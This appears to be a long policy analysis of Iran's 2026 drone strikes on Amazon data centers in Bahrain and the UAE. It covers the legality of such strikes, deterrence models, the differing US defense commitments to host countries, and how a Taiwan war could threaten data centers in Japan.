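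The legality of a strike is easiest to judge when a data center works only or mainly for the military. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, considers such a center a lawful target and includes those that support the Pentagon's cloud contract. Microsoft, for example, reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Virginia for the Defense Department alone.

Most commercial sites are harder to classify because they may hold military files alongside civilian data such as bank records. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the dominant view is that one effective military use can make the whole building a military objective. Even then, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI counts outages and lost data as part of that harm, even when nobody is hurt. The legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska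 and Michael Schmitt argue that an attacker who could destroy the servers with military data separately would have to spare the rest of the building.

An attacker can seldom know enough to apply these tests. Cloud companies do not publish which data centers their customers use, they can move work between buildings within minutes, and they may not know what a customer is running. Iran's legal position in March was weak for this reason. The tests depend on what an attacker had good grounds to believe at the time, so a later discovery of Pentagon files in Bahrain would not by itself justify the strike there. Separately, Iran would have to justify using force on Emirati and Bahraini territory at all.

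The laws of war give some support to attacks on AI data centers. Kalpouzos thinks that a center could become a lawful target while it is training a language model for military operations, for instance by improving the model's ability to classify objects. The Intercept raises the case of an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana that was used to help build Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. American forces reportedly used Claude to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Kalpouzos answers that whether a center is a lawful target depends on its use at the time of the attack, not on its past use.

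A strike also hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank with old ties to Iran's armed forces. RUSI notes that the United States and Israel attacked Iranian digital infrastructure both physically and through cyberattacks. The Bank Sepah strike does not contradict RUSI's description of the Amazon strikes as the first physical attack on a public cloud, since a bank's data center is not a public cloud.

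The legal test for Bank Sepah is the same as for Amazon. Computers that hold ordinary savers' accounts are civilian. If the bank also uses them to pay soldiers or buy weapons, the case for attacking them is stronger, but many lawyers would still object that money supports a war too indirectly. The United States has traditionally accepted a wider range of economic targets than most governments. Iran could apply that standard to American companies by arguing that a company that provides cloud services to the Pentagon supports a war at least as directly as a bank does.

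### Reach or lower risk?

Iran struck American data centers in host countries and none in the United States, as the argument from lower escalation risk predicts. But two features of the case would have produced the same result even if that argument were wrong.

The first is range. Iran's longest-range missiles fall thousands of kilometers short of the American mainland, whereas Dubai and Bahrain are a short flight across the Gulf. The earlier inequality assumed that the attacker could hit either site. To drop that assumption, let r be the chance that a weapon reaches its target and destroys it. The strike is then worthwhile only if

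r × B > p × C

An Iranian missile attack on a site in Virginia would have achieved nothing, however Washington might have responded, because r was practically zero there. If r was 0.8 in the Gulf, the illustrative values of 4 for B and 50 for C give a strike there an expected benefit of 3.2. With a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 2.5, so the strike is still worthwhile. A strike on Virginia with the same chance of retaliation is not, because its expected benefit is practically zero, so the difference in reach alone is enough to explain why Iran chose the Gulf.

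Iran's legal argument is further evidence that it attacked what it could reach. If it wanted to hit computers that served the American military, the cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon in Iowa and Virginia were much better targets than a commercial site in Bahrain.

The other complication is that President Trump had already started a war with Iran by March 2026, whereas after Abqaiq he had to decide whether damage to a partner's property was worth one. Iran was already under heavy bombing, so if Washington could or would do only a little more, C might be 5 instead of 50. Even a 50 percent chance of extra retaliation would then give the attacker an expected loss of only 2.5, the same as a 5 percent chance when C is 50.

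Iran's other actions suggest that it was not choosing targets to avoid angering the United States. It attacked American bases, where it was likely to kill soldiers, and the official count of American casualties in the war has since passed 850, according to The Intercept. It also publicly claimed responsibility for the data center strikes and threatened more. By contrast, in 2019, when war could still be avoided, Iran hid its role in the attack on Abqaiq.

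Concern about escalation may still have influenced Iran's choice of targets. Iran was already under bombardment, but it still had power stations and oil terminals to lose. It said it was responding to attacks on its steel plants, which suggests it was trying to match industrial damage with industrial damage, one way to keep a war limited. That claim could also have been an excuse for attacks Iran had already planned, and the published statements are not enough to determine which it was.

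The range of Iran's weapons also doesn't explain why the known damage was in the Gulf and not in Israel. Iranian weapons were already landing in Israel, where Amazon has its third Middle Eastern cloud region, and Amazon provides cloud services to the Israeli defense ministry. If Iran mainly wanted to disrupt its enemies' military computing, the Israeli region looks like a better target than Bahrain. Israel's stronger air defenses may fully explain the pattern, but it also fits RUSI's suggestion that Iran wanted to punish the Gulf states for hosting American companies.

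A proper test would need an attacker that was at peace with the United States and able to hit data centers in both places. Russia and China have missiles that can reach Virginia, and neither has fired one at an American data center anywhere.

### What Washington did about the data centers

Accounts by AP, RUSI and The Intercept describe the damage, the legal dispute and Amazon's advice to customers, but mention no American threat or reprisal specifically for the data centers. This is weak evidence of whether Washington would defend such sites in peacetime, because American aircraft were already bombing Iran when the drones struck Amazon's data centers. A raid in response to that attack would have looked like any other unless officials had announced its purpose.

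The case also adds no evidence on American deaths. According to The Record, Amazon did not say whether the March strikes had injured any employees. Its statements since then have been about equipment and data. If an American engineer had died, the government might have singled out the attack, as it did after Nawres Hamid's death in Iraq.

Amazon told its customers to move elsewhere and waived some of their bills, much as a company does after a natural disaster. AP notes that the guards, fences and cameras at its data centers are meant to keep out intruders. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection for foreign-owned sites on their territory, and what the owners should have to do in return.

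### No sign of an attempt to slow American AI

In its statements about the March and April strikes, Iran spoke of military support, espionage and revenge. Nothing it said suggests that it wanted to delay American AI development, and RUSI's list of plausible motives does not include slowing AI either.

Amazon's Gulf cloud regions rented general-purpose computing to banks, government offices and app companies. They also offered AI services. Those that failed in the UAE included Bedrock, which gives customers access to finished AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to build their own. Customers who lost access could use the same services in Europe or the United States. No evidence has emerged that the damaged buildings contained a large training cluster.

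Iran later threatened Stargate UAE, a much larger AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. The threat shows that Iran was interested in AI sites as targets, but it was part of the same campaign against American technology companies and does not show that Iran planned to win or stop an AI race. On March 11, the Tasnim news agency had published a list of "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" that named dozens of sites across the region, including Microsoft and Google sites.

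Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the analyst Sam Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centers to become more common as AI grows in importance, and not only in the Middle East. He may well be right that AI's importance gives attackers an incentive, but Iran's strikes only partly support his forecast. They show that cheap drones can disable a commercial cloud for months, though Iran's reasons for attacking came from a war that was not about AI.

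## What the United States has promised each host country

In March 2026, Iran hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, to which the United States had made different promises. A binding agreement required the United States to meet with Bahrain after an attack and discuss what to do. The UAE had been named a major defense partner and had a letter of intent to build on that status. Japan and most of Europe have defense treaties, but even those let the United States decide whether to use force.

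### What the texts require

| Host | Legal form | Trigger | What the United States must do | Infrastructure and cyberattack | How the commitment can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO allies | Treaty, 1949 | Armed attack on an ally in Europe or North America, or on allied forces in the treaty area | Assist with "such action as it deems necessary" | Covers any site on allied territory; a cyberattack may count | One year's notice; a 2023 law requires Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to agree |
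| Japan | Treaty, 1960 | Armed attack on either country in territory Japan administers | "Act to meet the common danger" under its constitutional processes | Covers any site on that territory; a cyberattack may count | One year's notice |
| Qatar | Executive order, 2025 | Armed attack on territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure | Take "all lawful and appropriate measures" | Names critical infrastructure, not cyberattack | Any president can revoke it at any time |
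| Bahrain | Binding agreement without a Senate vote, 2023 | External aggression or the threat of it | Meet immediately and develop a response | No specific trigger for either; promises cooperation on cybersecurity | Six months' notice, after five years in force |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed agreement, 2025, text not released | Not public | No public duty to defend | Not public | Not public |
| UAE | Presidential designation, 2024, and letter of intent, 2025 | None public | Cooperate and plan | None public | A president can drop the designation |

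Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. The words "as it deems necessary" let each ally choose how to help, which mattered in 1949 to senators who wanted to be sure that the treaty would not take away Congress's power to declare war. Article 6 limits the commitment to attacks on allied territory in Europe and North America, some Atlantic islands, and allied forces in and around those places. That area includes an American data center in Frankfurt, but not one in Abu Dhabi or an American base in the Gulf.

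Article V of the treaty with Japan covers an attack on any territory Japan administers, regardless of who owns the building that is hit. Neither that treaty nor the North Atlantic Treaty defines "armed attack." A missile strike on a data center would almost certainly qualify, but a cyberattack that shut down its cooling might not. NATO has accepted since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and the United States and Japan said in 2019 that one could trigger Article V. Under both treaties, governments would have to decide at the time whether a particular cyberattack qualified.

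A president may be able to leave a treaty without the Senate's approval, even though joining one requires it. President Carter ended the treaty with Taiwan without a Senate vote, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress who objected. Congress passed the 2023 law to prevent a president from leaving NATO in the same way, but the law does not cover the treaty with Japan.

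President Trump signed the Qatar order on September 29, 2025, twenty days after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha. Under the White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, the United States "shall regard" an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to American peace and security. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Order Pledging to Defend Qatar's Security* says this pledge is as far-reaching as those to America's closest allies, although Qatar appears to have promised nothing in return. It also notes that Congress had no formal role. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a promise to use American forces for another country requires a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses.

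CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the next president could easily reverse the order. A reversal may be less likely than this suggests, because the American military runs its Middle East operations from Al Udeid, a base in Qatar. A president who wanted to keep the base would have little reason to cancel the promise. The order might also bind the United States under international law. Just Security cites a 1974 case in which the International Court of Justice held France to a public declaration that it would stop nuclear tests in the Pacific. But the order rules out any right that Qatar could enforce in court.

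The words "critical infrastructure" add less protection for data centers than they seem to, because a missile that hit any building in Qatar would already be an attack on Qatari territory. The words would matter more for something outside that territory, such as an undersea cable, though only if the damage counted as an armed attack. An American company's data center may also not count as infrastructure "of the State of Qatar."

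Bahrain's agreement, which Britain joined in 2025, requires the parties to "immediately meet at the most senior levels" after aggression or a threat of it, according to the text from Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (*Comprehensive Security Integration and Prosperity Agreement*, 2026). The parties then carry out whatever economic, military or political response they have decided on. The Washington Institute reports that many people call this clause "Article 4.5." The name refers to NATO's Article 4, which provides for consultation, and Article 5, which provides for assistance. American officials told reporters that the agreement was legally binding but "does not cross the threshold of a treaty," according to AGSIW's *Bahrain Sets the Pace for Enhanced Gulf Security Cooperation*.

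According to the Middle East Institute, Saudi Arabia wanted a defense treaty but in November 2025 got a Strategic Defense Agreement, whose text the two governments did not release. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) mentions easier access for American arms companies and Saudi money to help cover American costs, but no duty to defend the kingdom. Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes arms sales easier but does not commit the United States to defend the country.

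The UAE's agreements with the United States mostly concern cooperation. A 1994 agreement, updated in 2019, provides for joint exercises, stored American equipment and arms transfers, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE-US Security Relationship*. President Biden named the country a major defense partner in 2024, and the letter of intent followed in May 2025. The letter is meant to provide "a structured roadmap" for further cooperation, according to Breaking Defense's *US and UAE ink agreement formalizing major defense partnership* (2025). The UAE therefore has the weakest public American commitment of the six host countries, although it hosts the largest American AI project in the Gulf.

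### How a promise changes the attacker's estimate

A promise to retaliate would add nothing if the United States would retaliate only when doing so was in its interest. In a 1997 article, "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests," the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a leader can make such a promise believable. He can tie his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish him for abandoning. He can also sink costs by spending money up front, for instance on a base, that he cannot recover whether or not he later fights.

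The two methods affect the later decision differently. Let V be what a president would gain by retaliating, R what retaliation would cost, and A the penalty for breaking a promise. He retaliates if

V + A > R

Suppose V is 3 and R is 5. Without a promise, he does nothing. If he has made a promise and breaking it would do him 4 units of harm, the left side rises to 7 and he retaliates. Money already spent on a base does not appear in the inequality, because he cannot recover it by fighting. But the spending is evidence that the government cares about the host, since it would not have spent the money otherwise.

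In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He admitted that real governments sometimes bluff, which his model could not explain.

A treaty that the Senate has approved probably creates a larger A than an executive order, because more politicians have endorsed it and later presidents inherit it. Trump would suffer politically for ignoring his own order on Qatar, but a successor could say he had never agreed to it. Qatar has sunk more than $8 billion into the base at Al Udeid since 2003, which gives a rival better evidence of how much Qatar values American protection than of how much Washington values Qatar. American troops are stronger evidence of Washington's interest, and an attack that killed them might also raise V, though research on tripwire forces suggests the effect is modest.

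Part of A is the damage to America's reputation. Schelling thought a country's reputation for action was one of the few things worth fighting over, because each commitment made the others more believable. Daryl Press disagreed in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how German leaders judged Britain and France in the 1930s, and how American and British leaders judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba. He found that they looked at the other side's current power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. In "Revisiting Reputation" (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied with statistical evidence that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes faced new challenges more often.

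Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) fits the Gulf better than either of these views. He argued that governments blame an ally's disappointing behavior on weak character but attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances. A patron that fails to act can therefore lose its allies' confidence even if its enemies still respect it. Gulf governments did draw lasting conclusions from American restraint after Abqaiq, and Middle East Eye's *Asset or liability* traces their doubts to that episode, but nobody has comparable evidence of what Iran's leaders concluded.

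### Evidence on whether defense pacts deter

Researchers have tested these ideas on two kinds of data, and their results seem at first to conflict. Paul Huth's 1988 article "Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War" examined 58 crises between 1885 and 1984 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded in 34 of them, or 59 percent. Success was more common when the defender could deny the attacker a quick victory and when the defender answered each move in kind, without bullying or giving way. In Huth's earlier study with Bruce Russett of 54 cases, a formal alliance between defender and target was associated with failed deterrence.

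Huth and Russett's cases don't show that alliances invite attacks, because they begin only after someone has made a threat. The data leave out attackers whom an alliance frightens off, since they usually never make a threat. Those who do threaten a state with a well-known ally have already taken the ally into account and are unusually determined. Fearon made this criticism in 1994. A study of crises can show what works after a threat has been made, but it leaves out most of what an alliance is supposed to achieve.

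Brett Ashley Leeds avoided this problem in "Do Alliances Deter Aggression?" (2003) by including peaceful years. For each year from 1816 to 1944, she checked whether one state in a pair started a militarized dispute with the other, meaning a threat, display or use of force. She controlled for factors such as relative power and distance. The chance of a dispute was a little over 25 percent lower if the potential target had an ally pledged to defend it, and nearly 50 percent higher if the potential attacker had an ally pledged to join an offensive. In 2011 Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the data to 2001 and again found that defense pacts reduced disputes.

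However, governments choose when and with whom to sign pacts, which can bias estimates of how well pacts work. Pacts will look less effective than they are if governments sign them when they feel threatened, and more effective if governments promise to defend only countries they would have defended anyway. In 2015, Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers tried to avoid this bias by comparing the same states before and after they formed an alliance. They found that new alliances rarely deterred disputes and, before the nuclear age, were often followed by wars. Leeds and Johnson disputed the design, partly because states seek allies when they already expect trouble.

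Studies of how often allies keep their promises are similarly skewed, because attackers prefer victims whose allies they expect to stay out, so promises that looked firm were less likely to be tested. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) found that allies honored about three-quarters of the commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) put the rate at 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent from 1945 to 2003.

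None of these studies measures attacks on foreign companies' property. The best estimate is that a defense pact moderately reduces open attacks by one state on another, but a single drone strike may be too small for the findings to apply.

### The same drone strike in Japan, Qatar and the UAE

Suppose a state at peace with the United States sends drones into an American-owned data center at night. The attack disables the site for months but kills nobody, and the attacker's identity is publicly known within a day.

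| Step | Japan | Qatar | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the strike as a danger to the United States | Automatic, if Washington accepts that it was an armed attack | Automatic on the same condition, while the order stands | Discretionary |
| Consult the host | Consultative; either government can request talks under Article IV | Consultative; the order requires joint contingency planning | Discretionary |
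| Take some action | Required, but Washington chooses what | Required, but the president chooses what | Discretionary |
| Use military force | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Report to Congress if forces enter hostilities | Automatic, within 48 hours | Automatic, within 48 hours | Automatic, within 48 hours |

No commitment makes military retaliation automatic. In all three countries, the only automatic step is the report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution, which comes after the president has acted. The treaty and the order make it harder for the United States to do nothing, but it could satisfy either with sanctions, extra air defenses or a cyber operation. After an attack in the UAE, a president could say that the United States itself had not been attacked, as Trump did after the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia, without contradicting any public text.

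Washington could avoid its obligation at an earlier stage by deciding that no armed attack had taken place. To include this in the earlier inequality, let w be the chance that Washington treats the strike as covered by a promise, m the chance that it uses force if so, and n the chance that it uses force anyway. Then

p = w × m + (1 − w) × n

In this example with invented values, n is 0.05 everywhere, and w is 0.8 in Japan and Qatar but zero in the UAE. If m is 0.4 under Japan's treaty and 0.2 under Qatar's executive order, then p is 0.33 in Japan, 0.17 in Qatar and 0.05 in the UAE. In the original example, where B was 4 and C was 50, a strike was no longer worthwhile once p reached 0.08. With the same B and C, the attacker would avoid Japan and Qatar and strike the UAE. But if Washington would respond only with a mild reprisal, so that C is 10, the threshold rises to 0.4 and even Japan's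 treaty would not deter a strike.

An attacker can also reduce w by hiding what it has done, so a precise treaty helps most against attacks that are easiest to recognize. If an unexplained fire damages the site in Japan, w may be only 0.1, and p falls to 0.085, barely above the threshold, even though the treaty has not changed.

### How the Gulf commitments worked in 2026

Iran attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council after the war began on February 28 (Quilliam and Alexander, 2026, *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson*). The attacks show what Washington thought its promises required, but not whether those promises would have deterred Iran in peacetime.

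Bahrain used its agreement on March 5, five days after the war began and three days after a drone damaged Amazon's site there. The senior officials at the meeting were Bahrain's national security adviser, the American commander in the region and the head of Britain's armed forces, according to a statement by the Kingdom of Bahrain (2026). They met by video (CENTCOM, *Bahrain, UK, U.S. Hold Virtual C-SIPA Defence Working Group Meeting*, 2026). They condemned Iran's aggression and reaffirmed their commitment to meet threats together, but announced no new response. Five days is arguably too long to count as "immediately," and the agreement might seem to call for more senior officials. But American forces were already fighting Iran and had little need of a meeting to decide whether to start. Iran attacked Bahrain again on April 1.

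The United States threatened Iran more specifically over Qatar. On March 18 Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, a Qatari complex that supplies about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Iran was retaliating for a strike on South Pars, its part of a gas field it shares with Qatar. Trump said Israel had attacked South Pars without American knowledge and would not do so again unless Iran attacked Qatar. If Iran did, he wrote, the United States would "massively blow up the entirety of the South Pars Gas Field," with or without Israel's consent.

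Soon afterward, Qatar's state energy company reported a new attack on the plant early on March 19, according to Argus Media's *Trump threatens South Pars as Qatar LNG plant hit again* (2026). Iran may have fired before it learned of Trump's threat. But an Iranian military spokesman said the same day that the response "had not yet ended," according to Human Rights Watch's *Attacks on Mideast Energy Infrastructure* (2026). The energy company's chief executive thought repairs might take three to five years.

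Trump issued no such threat over the Amazon sites. The executive order may explain the difference, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran's attacks on Gulf States have put them in US 'orbit'* connected the order to his defense of Qatar. But the loss of Ras Laffan also threatened world energy supplies, so he might have made the same threat without the order. Iran's attack on an American base in Qatar the year before drew no military response, according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Order Pledges US Will Defend Qatar in Event of Attack*. RANE's *Trump's Security Guarantees for Qatar Unlikely to Offer Enough Reassurance* (2025) predicted that the order would probably deter open Israeli attacks but not Iranian ones, and the forecast was right about Iran.

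Cook's *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War* reports that the UAE suffered the heaviest attacks in the first four weeks. The UAE also had the weakest American promise, but this does not prove that Iran chose it for that reason. The country is close to Iran and has many valuable targets, and Iran also attacked Qatar, which had a stronger promise. In the Lawfare account, Iran used the whole Gulf as a secondary theater to make the American campaign more expensive.

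American help did more to stop weapons in flight than to discourage Iran from firing them. With that help, the Gulf states intercepted most of the Iranian projectiles, but this did not save the data centers. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says American military support was the main outside help. The UAE received it without a defense treaty, so a commitment to share radar data and interceptors can be worth more during a war than a legal promise to regard an attack as serious.

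Saudi Arabia's agreement faced a separate test in September, when the Houthis fired missiles and drones at Riyadh. The Saudis asked the United States to join the fighting and Trump refused, according to a New York Times report carried in Ya Libnan's *Trump to meet Gulf Arab leaders as regional wars widen* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless said of the American commitments, "We are living up to those commitments now," according to Arab News' *US will honor defense commitments to Saudi Arabia, Rubio says*. Arab News' *Rubio says US will honor Saudi security commitments amid Yemen fighting* reports that the United States was providing intelligence and advice. The United States had also just moved ahead with a $24 billion sale of 48 F-35 fighters.

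Rubio may well have been right about the agreement's text, which outsiders cannot check. In *What Washington's defense pledge to Saudi Arabia means as Houthi attacks intensify* (Malvisi, 2026), the Saudi analyst Abdulaziz Sager said that Riyadh expected timely equipment, intelligence and operational support. If both governments understood the agreement that way, Washington kept its promise even though the attacks continued. On October 5 Rubio again declined to say whether American aircraft would help, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia has right to defend itself from Houthis, Marco Rubio says* (2026). Keeping the text secret gives the president room to decide, but attackers have to guess what it contains, and the refusal in September gave the Houthis some evidence.

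Gulf governments did not always want the United States to hit back harder. In May, Trump said he had called off a major strike on Iran after Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar asked him to. A host country that fears more missile attacks may prefer that the United States keep its promise in less visible ways.

### Whether a treaty can attract an attack

This reasoning assumes that an attacker would rather avoid a treaty ally. An attacker that wants to discredit the United States might prefer to strike one, because the US commitment makes a failure to respond more damaging, even though it also makes a response more likely. South Korea, the Philippines and every NATO member would have reason to worry if the United States failed to respond to a strike in Japan. Other governments would learn little from a failure to respond to a strike in the UAE, because the United States has promised the UAE little.

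For such an attacker, the break-even chance of a response was B/(B + C), or 0.074 with B at 4 and C at 50. If exposing an empty treaty raises B to 20, the break-even chance rises to 0.29. That is still below the invented figure of 0.33 for Japan, so the treaty deters the strike. If B rises to 30, the break-even chance is 0.375, and the attacker expects to gain from striking. A treaty therefore protects a data center from this kind of attacker only if it increases the chance or severity of a response enough to offset the attacker's larger gain.

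Leeds's results count against the idea that attackers often test treaties, since states with defensive allies faced fewer disputes. Testing a treaty also risks disaster for the attacker, because the allies might respond together and strengthen their alliance. The argument is more convincing for attacks that are small or ambiguous enough for the attacker to stop at once, such as the sabotage that NATO has struggled to answer in Europe. An attacker who disabled a transformer outside Tokyo would learn something about the alliance from its response, and could still call the damage an accident if Washington reacted strongly.

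Iran did not need to test whether the United States would fight in the Gulf in 2026, because it was already fighting. A formal treaty would not have removed the danger of hosting American bases and companies during that war, and it might have increased the danger if the host country had to accept more bases in return.

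## Japan in a war over Taiwan

Article V of the US–Japan treaty gives an American data center in Japan firmer legal protection than one in the Gulf has. But Japan hosts the air bases that American fighters would need in a war over Taiwan, and China has built missiles that can hit those bases. Such a war could reach a data center in Japan even if AI was not the cause.

### Chinese writing on missile campaigns

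China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) hopes to beat a strong opponent by breaking the connections that let its forces work together. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a widely cited Western account published by RAND, says that PLA thinkers increasingly see war as a clash between "operational systems" (quoted in The National Interest's *Less Attrition, More Precision*). In this view, an enemy loses when its system stops functioning, even if many of its troops and aircraft survive. An American Joint Staff report says that PLA doctrine treats this approach as its "basic operational method" (cited in OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China’s Destruction Warfare Doctrine*).

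Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, lists the key systems as command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance and intelligence, and support. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), from the US Army's training command (TRADOC), describes a likely order of attack. The PLA would first attack headquarters and command posts with missiles, jamming or cyberattacks. It would then attack the enemy's advanced weapons, support systems and finally morale. Information networks are a high priority because Chinese officers regard them as the central nervous system of a fighting force.

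PLA writers apply the same reasoning to air bases. The Stimson Center's *Cratering Effects* (2024) collects several examples. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, calls for attacks on air bases to "undermine enemy air strike plans." *Science of Campaigns* (2006), written by PLA instructors, had already recommended damaging runways to keep early-warning and combat aircraft from taking off. Researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science have also published simulations of how to block a runway.

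These writings are good evidence of how the PLA would try to fight if its leaders ordered an attack on American air power. They do not show that Beijing has decided to attack Japan, because textbooks prepare officers for many possible wars and the actual plans are secret.

### Missiles and practice targets

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists the conventional missiles China has in service. The medium-range ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles can fly 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers, far enough to reach most or all of Japan. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can fly 3,000 to 4,000 kilometers and reach Guam.

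China had 1,300 medium-range missiles and 300 launchers, according to the figures reproduced in *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force*. Two years earlier, the Pentagon had estimated 1,000 missiles and also 300 launchers. In the latest year, the intermediate-range force grew from 500 missiles and 250 launchers to 550 missiles and 300 launchers. In April 2026, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that China had 3,450 missiles of all ranges (The Washington Times, 2026).

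China could not fire all of these missiles at Japan, because the same force has to cover Taiwan, Guam and American ships. With about four medium-range missiles for each launcher, crews would also have to reload between salvos. The U.S. Department of Defense expects the PLA to struggle to assess damage in time to order repeat strikes. The department judges that Chinese leaders remain unsure whether their forces could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

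In an attack with conventional missiles, China would find a target in Japan easier to reach than one in the United States, as Iran did with targets in the Gulf. The longest-range conventional missile on the Pentagon's list, the DF-27, can fly 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, but Virginia is about 11,000 kilometers from Beijing. China's nuclear missiles can fly that far, but American commanders who saw one coming could not know whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

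Satellite images suggest that the Rocket Force, the PLA's missile branch, has rehearsed strikes on Japan. Thomas Shugart, an American submarine officer, raised the possibility in *Has China Been Practicing Preemptive Missile Strikes Against U.S. Bases?* (War on the Rocks, 2017). *Chinese missile-test sites appear to mirror US bases in Japan* (Robson and Cook, 2017) describes his side-by-side images of American facilities and test sites at the edge of the Gobi Desert. The Stimson Center mentions practice airfields that resemble Kadena, the large American air base on Okinawa.

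The Rocket Force probably wants to be able to hit those bases. The images cannot show under what circumstances it would do so, and armed forces practice for many attacks that they never carry out.

### What a missile campaign could achieve

In *First Strike* (2017), a Center for a New American Security report, Shugart and Gonzalez used public information about missiles, targets and defenses to simulate a surprise Chinese missile attack. In the simulation, missiles cratered the runways at every major American air base in Japan and destroyed more than 200 stranded aircraft. More missile defenses on land and at sea would have protected most targets north of Okinawa, according to a news story that Pacific Sentinel reposted as *Chinese Missiles Can Wipe Out US Bases In Japan* (2017). Shugart and Gonzalez thought stronger defenses would make Beijing less tempted to strike first in a crisis.

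For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report, the political scientists Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham designed a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They ran it 24 times, varying assumptions such as which countries took part and how well weapons worked. In most games the invasion failed, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. About nine in ten of the aircraft losses happened on the ground.

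In the standard version of the CSIS game, Japan let American forces fight from its bases but joined the war only if China attacked Japanese territory. CSIS called Japan the linchpin of the defense because American fighters could do little without bases there. American bombers could still attack the invasion fleet from farther away with long-range missiles.

The Stimson Center used a statistical model of repeated missile attacks to estimate how long China could keep the runways closed. Its researchers relied on public estimates of Chinese missiles, American defenses and runway repair times, and assumed that Japan would be the only other country in the region to let the United States use its bases. In the model, the bases stayed closed to large aircraft for longer than to fighters, because large aircraft need more undamaged runway.

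| American bases | Closed to fighters | Closed to refueling tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 12 days | More than a month |
| Guam and other Pacific islands | Nearly 2 days | At least 4 days |

The result for tankers matters more, because many American fighters cannot fly to Taiwan and back without refueling in the air. Spreading aircraft across more airfields, repairing runways faster and adding missile defenses all helped, but even with all three measures, tankers could not use the runways for at least the first several days.

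This is a more pessimistic view of defenses than the one CNAS published in 2017. Part of the difference is due to the growth of China's arsenal, which doubled its medium-range missile launchers and tripled its intermediate-range ones in the five years to 2024. The two studies also measured different things, and a defense that saves many buildings and aircraft may still let through enough warheads to crater a runway.

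*Concrete Sky*, a 2025 Hudson Institute study by Shugart and Timothy Walton, counted more than 800 hardened aircraft shelters at Chinese air bases, over twice as many as in the early 2010s. Over the same period, the United States added only two within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, excluding South Korea. An attacker with sheltered aircraft has less to fear from retaliation against its own aircraft, which makes an early strike on an opponent's exposed aircraft more attractive.

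China might still lose. The CSIS games usually ended with Taiwan remaining autonomous after heavy American losses on the ground, and the Stimson researchers called an invasion "a daunting gamble" even if China controlled the air. They worried more that Chinese leaders might think a month without American tankers was long enough to achieve a fait accompli.

### Beijing's choice between striking and sparing Japan

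An early strike would catch the most aircraft on the ground. The National Interest's *Missile Strikes on U.S. Bases in Asia* reports that Shugart and Gonzalez saw a large advantage in striking first with precise long-range weapons. In 2015, a witness had warned the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that American air power in the region depended on a few bases and aircraft carriers, and that this might tempt Beijing to attack while tensions were high.

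A missile attack on American bases in Japan would be an attack on Japan. It would trigger the defense commitment in the US-Japan security treaty and almost certainly bring Japan's own ships, submarines and aircraft into the war. If China left Japan alone, the Japanese government would face a hard decision about whether to let the United States fight from those bases. A 1960 agreement attached to the treaty requires Washington to consult Tokyo before using them for combat that is not in defense of Japan. China could hope that Tokyo would refuse, or hesitate long enough for the invasion to succeed.

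A Japanese refusal would matter a great deal because the United States has few alternatives to bases in Japan. The Philippines has ruled out offensive action against China from the bases it opened to American forces in 2023, according to the Stimson Center. South Korea's defense minister rejected using American troops stationed in his country in a war over Taiwan.

A simple comparison shows how the decision depends on Japan's expected behavior. Let L be the loss that China would suffer from fighting both Japan's forces and the American forces based there. Let j be the chance that Japan joins the war if China leaves it alone, and let s be the share of L that a surprise strike would prevent. Sparing Japan costs China j × L on average, while striking costs (1 − s) × L because Japan then joins for certain. Striking is better for China if

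j > 1 − s

As an illustration, if a surprise attack would prevent 40 percent of the loss, China does better by striking only if it thinks Japan is more than 60 percent likely to enter the war.

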